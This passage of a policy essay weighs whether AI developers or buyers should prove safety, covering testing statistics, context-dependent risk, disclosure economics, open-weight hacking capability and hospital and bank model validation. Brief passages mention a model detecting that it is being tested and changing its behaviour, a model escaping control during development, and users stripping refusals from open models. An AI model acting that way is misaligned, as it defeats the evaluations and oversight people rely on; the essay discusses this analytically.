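An opponent can accept this arithmetic and still reject the premise, because the arithmetic shows only that someone should run the test once. If each of the 500 buyers checked 60 drafts and found no failures, each could rule out only a failure rate above about 1 in 20, but pooling their results would give them the 30,000 trials. An outside laboratory could also run the whole test. The best reply is that buyers can pool results from real use only after patients have been exposed to the risk, whereas a developer can arrange a test before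 the first sale and again before each update. So the developer should make sure that the test happens, even if someone else runs it.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, that the failure rate stays the same, and that nobody is trying to make the model fail. AI testing can violate all of these assumptions.

Real users ask things that testers don't think of. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a 2017 figure from Google that 15% of each day's searches were new. Users also ask far more questions than any test includes, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes how failures can appear after release for that reason alone. The paper proposes measuring how likely each test question is to produce a bad answer and using the riskiest ones to forecast failures at scale. This takes far fewer questions than waiting for failures to appear, but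 the forecast is accurate only if the pattern in the test continues in real use.

Asking the same question many times doesn't produce independent trials. If a tester asks 300 questions 100 times each, the 30,000 answers cover only 300 situations. But asking each question only once can miss failures. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), researchers repeated fixed prompts and found failures in about 5.5% of answers, even at the setting that makes a model's output least random. Estimates based on only a few repeats had been close to zero.

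The formula doesn't hold for an adversary. Someone who wants a forbidden answer keeps trying questions until one works, rather than picking one at random, and can then reuse or share it. The 30,000 clean trials might therefore be good evidence about patients' messages but almost no evidence about a determined attacker.

Finally, someone has to define a failure before the test starts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares narrow and broad definitions. Counting incoherent answers as failures adds about 6 percentage points to the failure rate of OpenAI's GPT-OSS and almost nothing to that of Google's Gemma. But Gemma more often answered requests that it should have refused. A developer that chose its definition after seeing the results could make either model look better. The same study estimates the harm in use by multiplying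 the failure rate by the number of questions. At 1 failure in 10,000, a model that answers 10 million messages a day would fail about 1,000 times daily.

### The company that creates the risk should justify it

Most people expect a company that endangers others for profit to explain why the danger is acceptable. If companies have a duty to do this, the hospital seems to have it too, because the hospital also benefits from the assistant, and the assistant can't harm a patient until the hospital switches it on.

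Kierans and colleagues have an answer for the largest risks, which can exist before there are any buyers. Someone could steal a model from the developer, or it could escape control during development. They also cite a worry that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods before selling them. Hospitals don't help create these risks, but developer, vendor and hospital all contribute to the risk of a missed emergency, so under the premise each has something to justify.

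The reason for requiring the justification before the sale is less obvious. A developer that expects to pay for any harm already has a reason to be careful, and courts can examine its conduct afterwards. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio. The court held the owner at fault even though most tugboats had none, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. A court might likewise fault a developer for skipping a cheap safety test, even if its rivals skipped it too.

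Making companies pay for harm afterwards works badly when the harm is larger than they can afford, because they have too little financial reason to prevent it. Kierans and colleagues compare this with nuclear power, where US law caps liability for an accident at the most insurance the industry can get. The cap doesn't reduce the damage an accident can do. The case for requiring proof of safety in advance is therefore strongest for catastrophes. For smaller harms, such as a wrong answer about a rash, the threat of a lawsuit may be enough to make companies careful.

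### Buyers cannot speak for outsiders

A sale could satisfy both buyer and developer and still leave other people worse off. A hospital can accept a risk to its own budget, but its patients are not party to the contract. The hospital at least has duties to those patients. A company that buys the same model to write advertisements has no relationship with the people a criminal might defraud with it, and little reason to ask the developer about that risk.

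It doesn't follow that the developer should speak for those people, because it is even further from the patient than the hospital is. According to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), developers that write and apply their own safety frameworks already decide which risks society should tolerate, even though their own conduct is in question.

Defenders of affirmative safety can agree with all of that, because having to prove safety is different from judging the evidence. Wasil and colleagues would have a regulator set the limits and make the final decision. But this reply depends on having a regulator, because without one a developer would only have to persuade itself, or a buyer who has no reason to consider outsiders.

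When a regulator is involved, the premise supports putting the burden of proof on the developer. Outsiders rarely know which model affected them, and they have no test results. If a model were presumed acceptable until someone proved otherwise, the work would fall on people who, according to El-Mhamdi and colleagues, lack the money and data to do it.

### The objection that this amounts to a ban

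One reader of the 2023 post thought it most obviously meant a ban on AI development. The discussion had mentioned proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and the reader objected that nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like. The rule would make sense if people already knew that some types of model were safe, because a developer could then show that it had built one of them.

The reader also doubted that a weaker version would do much good. Officials might approve anything that came with thousands of pages of documents. Or they might ask developers to prove only something narrow, such as that a model never produces a racial slur, which would have little to do with whether the model was safe.

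The usual reply is that the standard can be lower than certainty. Another reader suggested the term "burden of evidence" and expected that, in practice, developers would report how much they had spent trying to make the model misbehave and that they had found no problems. The limits that Wasil and colleagues suggest are all above zero. Developers also already release models without certainty, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

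A limit above zero answers the objection that proof must mean certainty, but it doesn't help if nobody can measure the risk. The table above suggests that 300,000 clean trials would support a claim of 1 in 100,000. Those trials would measure how often a model gives a dangerous answer. The sample limit for biological weapons applies to how often the world suffers a disaster, which also depends on who gets the answer and what they can do with it.

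*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) contains a theorem about the same difficulty. For any number of independent trials, there is a rate of harm so low that a clean result is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the questions are. Combining several kinds of test may not solve this problem if the model detects the testing and changes its behaviour in all of them.

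A developer would therefore need evidence from inside the model or from how it was built. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no findings about models' internal workings that would add much to a safety argument, and of few formal guarantees for the most advanced models. A requirement that developers prove safety would in effect have banned any model that might plausibly help with a biological weapon if the regulator had set the limit at 1 in 100,000 and accepted nothing weaker than a measured rate. The same requirement would let models through if the regulator set a looser limit or left more room for expert judgment.

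Some supporters would accept a ban. El-Mhamdi and colleagues called for a moratorium on the large-scale deployment and sale of large AI models. If their mathematics rules out a model that is both accurate and secure, an honest certifier would have to refuse every accurate model.

A company that cannot prove safety can also make a more limited decision than full deployment. In the exercise by Barrett and colleagues, the robotics company could not make a case for using the coding agent as it had first planned. The team added controls around the agent and, instead of deciding to deploy it, decided to pay for more controls and evidence. The company was fictional and the team had no real test data, so the exercise only illustrates what might happen. A real company might be less patient if a competitor were about to release a similar product.

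The worry about paperwork is harder to answer because lowering the standard doesn't remove it. Barrett and colleagues warn that companies increasingly produce safety documents under time pressure and with the help of AI, so a coherent document no longer shows that anyone understands the system. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, when serious problems persisted despite formal compliance. As one remedy, Barrett and colleagues propose testing the decision-maker, for example by asking them to predict how the system will behave. They have designed such tests but not yet tried them.

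### The objection that proof protects the largest firms

The reader who feared thousands of pages of documents also expected that only companies with compliance departments could produce them. Testing costs partly support this. A developer that spends $60,000 on 30,000 trials pays $120 per customer if it has 500 customers, but $12,000 per customer if it has five. Economies of scale are a reason for developers to do the testing, but they also favour the biggest developers.

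There is little evidence on actual costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17% of the total expense of an AI system. That estimate dates from 2021, three years before the EU adopted the final law, and doesn't distinguish small companies from large ones. If every company paid 17%, the rule would be expensive but wouldn't necessarily give large firms an advantage, because that advantage comes from costs that stay the same however much a company sells.

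Kierans and colleagues think good documentation can save developers money by reducing their legal exposure. They cite research on nuclear operators, based partly on work with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that thorough records of how a company manages risk can also make insurance and financing easier to get. They add that strict documentation rules have not stifled innovation in aviation. Neither industry offers much reassurance that small firms can compete under such rules, because nuclear operators are large companies and two manufacturers build most of the world's large airliners. But aviation doesn't show that safety rules drive out small firms either, since there are other reasons it has so few manufacturers, such as the cost of developing an aircraft.

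A more direct answer is to require proof from fewer developers. Affirmative safety would apply only to the most capable and dangerous AI. The Senate draft that Stan describes would cover only models with the most advanced capabilities, which in the United States come from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies of that size can afford 30,000 trials. A small company would be exempt until its model became capable enough to be covered. It would then face the full cost at once, possibly with far fewer customers to spread it across.

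## The argument that safety can only be shown in use

Some researchers argue that whether a model does harm depends on who uses it, for what and with which checks, so a developer that tests it before the first sale lacks the most important facts. They therefore reject the assumption that a model has a level of safety for developers to measure, which underlies the case for making developers prove safety. A separate economic argument is that developers may supply the evidence without any legal duty if buyers refuse to pay full price for untested products.

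### Models without a context

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that safety depends on context in a March 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, for the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may contain only a notice that a deadline is close and a link to a web page with the details. The harmful part is the web page, which the model does not have access to. A marketing department could ask for almost the same email, so a model could avoid helping with phishing only by refusing to write emails.

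The argument also applies to disinformation. A model that refused to write anything false would still summarise true news stories, and a propagandist could add misleading context. It applies to bioterrorism too, because much of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is ordinary biology.

Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to sit outside the model, as email scanners and lists of harmful web addresses do. They think it is pointless to test whether people can misuse a model, because they always can. They would rather have testers find out what new abilities attackers have gained, so that others can prepare.

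Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI lab Answer.AI, reached a similar view while opposing SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill required developers to take precautions before training a model and before deploying it against "critical harms", such as mass casualties and the spread of chemical or nuclear weapons (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), Howard compared a model to a word processor or a web browser. The maker of such a tool cannot ensure that everyone will use it harmlessly. If the law made the maker liable anyway, Howard expected that only big companies with well-funded legal teams would make such tools. Howard wanted the law to regulate the use of AI in high-risk areas, such as healthcare and criminal justice.

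Two months later, in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), Howard added a distinction between releasing a model and deploying a system. Releasing a model means handing over its code and its weights, the numbers that training produces, while deploying a system means running the model as part of an application or service. Weights do nothing by themselves, so Howard argues that only deployment can cause harm directly and that the law should cover only deployment.

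This would excuse fewer companies than it seems to, because Howard counts OpenAI's service for software companies as a deployment, and the products those companies build on it as further deployments. By that definition, the developer behind the hospital's message assistant and the vendor have deployed separate systems, and a law written along Howard's lines would cover both. It would excuse only developers that publish their models' weights for others to run.

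It's also unclear who would carry the burden of proof for misuse if developers didn't. In a phishing attack, the user is the criminal and the victim is an outsider. Narayanan and Kapoor don't assign the burden to buyers, and they admit that responsibility becomes "extremely messy". They think developers morally owe a share of the costs of misuse because they profit from the good uses. They suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse.

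Their essay barely covers the hospital's main worry. They wrote mostly about misuse and thought their argument applied less strongly to accidents and bias. They excluded harms from people relying on flawed medical advice, such as a draft that tells a patient to wait when she needs an ambulance, and agreed that studying the model makes sense for those harms.

Safety engineering gives the context argument better support when the risk is an accident. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) use "downstream safety" for the traditional engineering practice of assessing a system in the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, that setting includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Safety work on large language models is usually upstream. It addresses questions that don't depend on a particular application, such as whether a model could evade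 human control. The hospital needs to know whether a model is safe in its own setting, but most of the evidence a developer can offer before a sale is upstream.

### One model, two error rates

Context can change the result a great deal even when nobody misuses anything. Suppose that a model makes errors on 1% of easy messages, such as a request to move an appointment, and on 10% of hard ones, such as vague symptoms from someone with several illnesses. Its overall error rate is:

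(share of easy messages × 1%) + (share of hard messages × 10%)

If 95% of the messages in the developer's test are easy, the overall error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10%, or 1.45%. If half of the hospital's messages are hard, its rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10%, or 5.5%. The hospital would see 55 errors per thousand messages, where the developer's report implied 14 or 15. Both figures are correct, and the developer has not been dishonest.

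An overall score can also lead the hospital to buy the wrong product. Suppose a rival model makes errors on 2% of easy messages and 4% of hard ones:

| | First model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on easy messages | 1% | 2% |
| Errors on hard messages | 10% | 4% |
| Overall, developer's mix (95 to 5) | 1.45% | 2.1% |
| Overall, hospital's mix (50 to 50) | 5.5% | 3.0% |

The first model looks better in the developer's test, but it would make almost twice as many errors in the hospital.

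A developer can address this before it has any customers by publishing the two error rates separately. If *h* is the share of hard messages, the first model's overall error rate is 1% + 9% × *h*. The developer could then claim that the rate stays below 2% as long as fewer than one message in nine is hard. The hospital would count its own hard messages and see that the claim doesn't apply to it. So a developer can still prove something in advance, in the conditional form that Barrett and colleagues recommend.

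The developer and the hospital would also have to define "hard" the same way. If the hospital's hard messages are harder than the developer's, and the model gets 20% of them wrong, the overall error rate rises to 10.5%. Agreeing on labels may be difficult, since the Boston and Medicaid studies differed even in how they judged which messages were urgent.

The rate at which errors reach patients also depends on the staff. If the hospital's staff let through 58% of errors, roughly the share that got past clinicians in the Kenyan clinics, the 5.5% error rate would fall to about 3.2%. If they caught nine errors in ten, it would fall to 0.55%, lower than the figure from the developer's test. A developer cannot know in advance what share of errors a hospital's staff will catch.

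### Buyers who count silence against the seller

The hospital can do these sums only if the developer publishes the two error rates. A law could require publication, but it might be unnecessary. In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that buyers can get sellers to disclose information by assuming the worst about those who stay silent.

Suppose four vendors sell assistants worth 100, 80, 60 and 40 to the hospital. The hospital knows these four values but not which assistant has which, and it pays each vendor what it expects its assistant to be worth. Disclosure is free, and the hospital can check whatever a vendor discloses.

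- If every vendor stays silent, the hospital pays the average, 70. The vendor worth 100 does better by disclosing.
- The three silent vendors are now worth 60 on average, so the vendor worth 80 discloses too.
- The last two are worth 50 on average, so the vendor worth 60 also discloses.
- Only one vendor is still silent, and the hospital can work out that its product is worth 40.

The hospital has learned the value of every product without needing a law. In effect, it has put the burden of persuasion on the vendors, because a vendor that discloses nothing gets the lowest price. The hospital and a vendor could then write the disclosed figures into their contract.

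The result changes if disclosure is expensive. Suppose a vendor has to pay 15 for a credible test. The vendor worth 100 still discloses and keeps 85. The vendor worth 80 also discloses and keeps 65, which is more than the 60 it would get by staying silent along with the two weaker vendors. But the vendor worth 60 would keep only 45 if it disclosed, so it stays silent. The vendor worth 40 does too, and the hospital pays 50 for either product.

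A legal duty to disclose wouldn't obviously improve on this. It would cost the two silent vendors a total of 30, and its main effect on prices would be to shift 10 from the worse vendor to the better one. The duty would be worth more if the hospital would refuse the worst product once it knew which one it was.

The argument depends on conditions that often fail for AI, one of which is that buyers can check vendors' claims. If the vendor worth 40 can claim to be worth 100 without anyone finding out, every vendor will make the same claim, and the hospital will go back to paying 70 for everything. A hospital can easily check how fast an assistant replies, but it would struggle to run enough trials to check a claim about very rare errors. An auditor could confirm every number behind the developer's 1.45% without making that figure any more useful to the hospital.

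Vendors also need to know what their own products are worth. Suppose that each of the four has only an even chance of having tested its product, and that the hospital can't tell an untested vendor from one hiding a bad result. On average, it would face two untested vendors, with products worth 70 each, and one silent tested vendor, with a product worth 60 or 40, which averages 50. A silent vendor's product is then worth (70 + 70 + 50) ÷ 3, or about 63, on average. A vendor that knows its product is worth 60 therefore gains by staying silent, even though disclosure is free.

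Some developers may prefer not to know whether their models can be misused. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a developer that found its model useful for hacking, and couldn't prevent this, would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing such a model, so it would be better off not checking.

Buyers also have to draw the right conclusion from a vendor's silence. A hospital that has never tested an AI product might treat silence as normal and keep paying 70. The vendors whose products are worth 60 and 40 would then stay silent and be overpaid by 10 and 30.

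For safety, the most important condition is the one about outsiders. All four values measure only what the assistant is worth to the hospital. If the model inside an assistant is also very good at writing phishing emails, the assistant is worth no less to the hospital, so the hospital has little reason to ask about this ability and the vendor has little reason to mention it. Buyers could therefore learn everything they wanted to know without the people most at risk learning anything.

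### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. Both arguments are harder to apply to such models. A user may have no contract with the developer and pay it nothing, and so may be unable to respond to the developer's silence by offering a lower price.

In some ways, open-weight models suit the view that users should prove a model is safe, because users gain the control that the developer gives up. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, note that companies building on open models keep control of their safety tools and can avoid unexpected model updates. A hospital that downloaded its model could test one version and keep it for years. It would also have more safety work to do, since most models sold as online services come with some built-in filters.

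Official guidance already gives much of this work to the organisation that runs the model. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to decide, before connecting an AI agent to real data, who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it.

Howard adds that a developer can't answer for what other people turn its model into. Howard's example is Qwen 2, a Chinese model that gave the government's official answers to political questions and called reports of detention camps in Xinjiang a lie. Other programmers trained it further, for about 0.03% of the original training time, and the new version described mass detentions in Xinjiang. Howard concludes that developers couldn't publish any powerful model if they had to show it was safe first.

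Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in October 2026, is evidence against the strongest form of this view, in which models are neither safe nor unsafe. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot wanted to avoid publishing a model that would push the limits of hacking ability, so it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and practice tasks while keeping the model's general coding skills.

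Moonshot then measured the effect on a test of finding and exploiting real software flaws. The figures come from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

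The difference of 9.5 percentage points comes from what Moonshot put into the training, and it is the same for a hospital as for a criminal because both download the same file. *The Conscience Fallacy*, which otherwise favours looking at the whole system, warns that a flaw in one set of weights reaches every deployment at once unless a later safeguard catches it. A criminal running a private copy has no reason to add one. Only Moonshot could reduce the hazard for every user at once, and it had to do so before publication, although Howard is right that the file does nothing until somebody runs it.

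The same figures also support Narayanan and Kapoor. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. That training raised the hacking score by almost 48 points even with the cyberattack material removed, and leaving the material in would have added fewer than 10 more. Most of the new hacking ability apparently came with the general coding skill that Moonshot wanted to keep. A developer that wanted to remove all of that ability might have to make the model worse at ordinary programming, just as it could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

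Outside testers have also measured this kind of ability without knowing who would use the model. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro attacked three simulated networks about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

The institute had tested the earlier Kimi K3 in July with its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) predates Moonshot's own deadline for publishing the weights. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 helped the testers develop attacks, and its safeguards didn't prevent this.

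For an open model, ability matters more than refusals, because users can remove the refusals. Howard's Qwen example is mainly about what a model will say. The altered version probably drew on facts the original had already learned. Adding an ability the developer left out would presumably take more effort, because someone would have to gather suitable material and train the model on it. Cheap retraining is therefore a good reason to doubt claims about how an open model will behave, but a weaker reason to doubt claims about what it can't do.

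Moonshot's decision resembles a test that Narayanan and Kapoor proposed in 2024, which assesses a new model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's open model at hacking without the cuts, but it scored lower with them, so by that measure its release added little marginal risk.

But every developer can make the same comparison with the last model somebody else published, and the general level of capability can still rise, as the AI Security Institute found it has. In July it estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on offensive cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Its December results suggest that the gap has broadly held while both kinds of model have become more capable.

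American companies disagree about whether the government should restrict such releases. Masnick (2026) reports that in July the chipmaker Nvidia organised an open letter against limits, which OpenAI and Google signed a few days late and Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic, which has never published a model's weights, says it doesn't want a ban. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, fear that new rules could ban open models by accident. A duty to prove safety before release could have that effect if it covered everything users might later do to a model, but a duty to test for specified abilities, as Moonshot did, would not necessarily do so.

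Narayanan and Kapoor now put their position less starkly than in the title of their 2024 essay. François and colleagues, who include Kapoor, think safety is at least as much a property of the system as of the model, but still call the safety of the underlying model crucial. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) describes alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended, as one defence among many. They expect very capable models to remain widely available and want society's resilience to become central. If resilience means measures like the email scanners Narayanan and Kapoor recommended in 2024, much of the work would fall to organisations other than the developer and the hospital.

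### Which claims depend on use

The context argument fully applies to a claim that the assistant stays within the hospital's limit for missed emergencies, because whether it does depends on the hospital's patients and nurses. The developer can supply some of the numbers, but only someone who can see the hospital's messages can finish the calculation.

The argument also applies to any promise that nobody will misuse a model. Neither a developer nor a buyer can honestly make that promise, so demanding proof from either would achieve nothing. It would be more useful to ask, for example, what would stop a phishing email from reaching its victim, whoever wrote it.

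The argument applies only in part to a claim about errors on a stated kind of message. A developer can measure how often its model makes errors on hard messages before it has any customers. The hospital still has to check that its own hard messages are similar to those the developer tested.

The argument is weakest against claims that a model can't do something. If skilled testers with good tools can't get a model to break into a simulated network, a hospital clerk won't do it by accident, and most criminals won't manage it either. Good behaviour in tests carries over to real use less reliably, because the next user may phrase a request differently or remove the filters. A developer can therefore test for inability before release, and if the model is open, it can't correct a mistake later. But such claims are becoming harder to make. A model that solves 81% of hacking tasks can clearly hack,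 so its developer can claim only that it is less capable than some other model.

Some harms don't depend on context. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for sexual images of children, which are unacceptable however they are used, and want developers to train models to refuse requests for them. Kierans and colleagues raise the risk that someone steals a model before it has any users. That risk doesn't depend on context either, and only the developer could show that it had protected the weights.

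## How well buyers can test for themselves

Some claims about an AI product depend on the buyer's own patients, customers or staff, so the buyer has to do at least part of the testing. Hospitals and banks have bought prediction software for years, and there is a fair amount of evidence about how well they check it. Most of this evidence is about models that produce a risk score instead of text. These models are easier to test than the message assistant because the buyer eventually learns whether the patient fell ill or the borrower stopped paying.

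### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection damages the organs, and patients do better if treatment starts early. In 2018 the health records company Epic released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on patients at their own hospital. They measured the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, which would be 50% if the model guessed. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports Epic's own figure as 76% to 83% and the researchers' figure as 63%.

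The researchers also counted alerts, using a cut-off within the range that Epic recommended. They examined 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis, according to NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute. The model missed 1,709 of these, or 67%. It sent alerts for 18% of all stays, or about 6,900, and only 843 of those involved sepsis. Staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case, even if they ignored every repeat alert.

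Epic and the Michigan researchers got different results because they measured the model's performance differently. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one used by US health agencies, and they discarded any score that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. But it measured how well the model predicted sepsis that doctors had recognised, and hospitals buy an alarm mainly to catch cases that doctors haven't recognised.

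*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside studies in which the same model's scores ranged from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, each hospital can train this version on local data, and Epic built it around a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Both changes address the earlier criticisms.

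*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. It performed better than the old version at all four. Its ranking scores were 82% to 92%, compared with 83% to 86% in Epic's own tests, so this time the developer's figures were a reasonable guide to what buyers found.

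The four health systems still got quite different products. To compare them, Wong and colleagues set the cut-off at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The last two rows of this table are approximate and follow from their figures:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking score | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Cut-off needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
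| Patients flagged per 1,000 visits | 190 | 150 | 80 | 50 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 25 | 38 | 21 | 11 |

If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and it could not have foreseen this from Epic's overall figures. The model did worse at the two systems made up only of large specialist centres, which had sicker patients and more sepsis that began late in the stay.

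The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour. Wong and colleagues left them out because the model gives no reliable score in that time to a patient without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases.

The study has other limits. All four systems had trained the model on their own past patients, so the results don't apply to a hospital that skips this step. The alerts were also live during the test, so an alert may have led a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that later counted as evidence of sepsis, which would make the model look better than it was. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

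Many hospitals were slow to act on this evidence. By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version as of August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Which hospitals check

Most hospitals don't have a medical school and researchers who specialise in this kind of test, as Michigan does. A January 2025 study in *Health Affairs* used a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, about 65% of which used predictive models. The University of Minnesota, where some of the researchers work, reports that 61% of the hospitals with such models evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, local testing was more common at hospitals that built their own tools, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger system.

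The next year's survey shows some improvement. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that the share of hospitals checking most or all of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71%, and for bias from 44% to 57%. The differences between hospitals remained large in 2024:

| Type of hospital | Checked most or all models for accuracy | For bias |
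|---|---|---|
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% |
| Uses the leading records vendor | 80% | 64% |
| Uses another records vendor | 52% | 45% |

These figures probably overstate how much testing hospitals do. Only about half of the hospitals invited took part, and one person, usually the head of IT, answered for each hospital. A hospital could count a quick look at a vendor's dashboard as an evaluation. Fifteen percent of respondents didn't know whether their hospital had checked for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether it had checked for bias.

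*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) uses the same survey to examine whether careful hospitals were the first to adopt generative AI. About a third of hospitals with predictive models did not routinely check them for accuracy or bias, or monitor them once in use. Of those hospitals, 28% were already using generative AI in their records systems.

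Generative AI then spread quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals reported using it in 2025, and 42% used AI to write messages to patients. Of the hospitals that used AI for messages, 77% relied only on a tool from their records vendor. Hospitals have therefore mostly bought message assistants ready-made, and the 2023 survey suggests that hospitals test ready-made tools less often than their own.

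### How a bank checks a model it cannot open

Banks buy many of the models they use to decide who gets a loan and which payments look fraudulent. Their supervisors have published guidance on checking models since 2011. The current version is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which three federal agencies issued in April. Under this guidance, a bank is supposed to validate a vendor's product, either itself or through an outside firm, even if the vendor withholds its code, data or methods.

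The guidance divides validation into examining the model's design, comparing its outputs with what happened, and continuing to monitor it. Suppose a bank buys a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. To examine the design, the bank can ask what data the vendor used, which assumptions it made and how the model performed in development. If the vendor won't explain the method, the bank can run another model on the same applicants and investigate where the two disagree.

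The bank can do the second part without the vendor's help. It runs the model on, say, 10,000 old loans whose outcomes it knows. If the model predicts 300 defaults and 450 borrowers defaulted, the bank knows that the model underestimates the risk by a third, though not why. It can reject the model or adjust the predictions upwards. But the bank has outcomes only for people it lent to, so it can't learn how accurate the model is for applicants it turned away.

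A bank should normally validate a model before first using it. If the bank can't wait, the guidance suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The people who challenge the model should have the necessary expertise, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. A hospital committee that has already announced its new AI assistant to the press may not be independent enough to assess it objectively.

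But the guidance is weaker than it sounds. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes its treatment of vendor models as streamlined compared with the 2011 version. Most importantly for the message assistant, the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly.

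In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled that gap with a separate framework for examining how banks use AI, which the agency now calls "Super Intelligence". OCC (2026) bases the level of risk on what could go wrong and how much the AI can do by itself. By that measure, a simple program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no requirements for banks. The framework lets them adapt the scope and frequency of validation when a model comes from a third party or changes continuously.

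*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that questions about AI have become part of routine bank examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes a set of questions, documents and risk tiers for state examiners, whose agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Having to answer an examiner gives a bank a reason to test, one that most hospitals lack. It is unclear whether banks' tests are good, because banks rarely publish them and there is no equivalent of the Michigan study for a purchased credit model.

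### Public bodies and shared tests

Public bodies don't necessarily test more than other buyers, even though they have duties to everyone they serve. In Chang and colleagues' survey, 53% of government-owned hospitals checked most or all of their predictive models for accuracy, compared with 72% of non-profit hospitals and 83% of for-profit ones. For bias, the figures were 43%, 55% and 83%. The reason is unclear from the survey, but money and size may matter more than ownership.

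A government can avoid some of the duplication by testing once for many agencies. In 2025 the US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, opened USAi, a platform where those agencies can try models from several developers before choosing one. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute already test how well advanced models attack computer networks. Agencies have no reason to repeat those tests, since the results don't depend on which agency uses the model.

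A central test is less useful for questions about an agency's own work, because a tax office and a veterans' hospital receive different letters. The sepsis study suggests a compromise: all four health systems used the same definitions and method on their own patients, then combined the results without sharing patient data.

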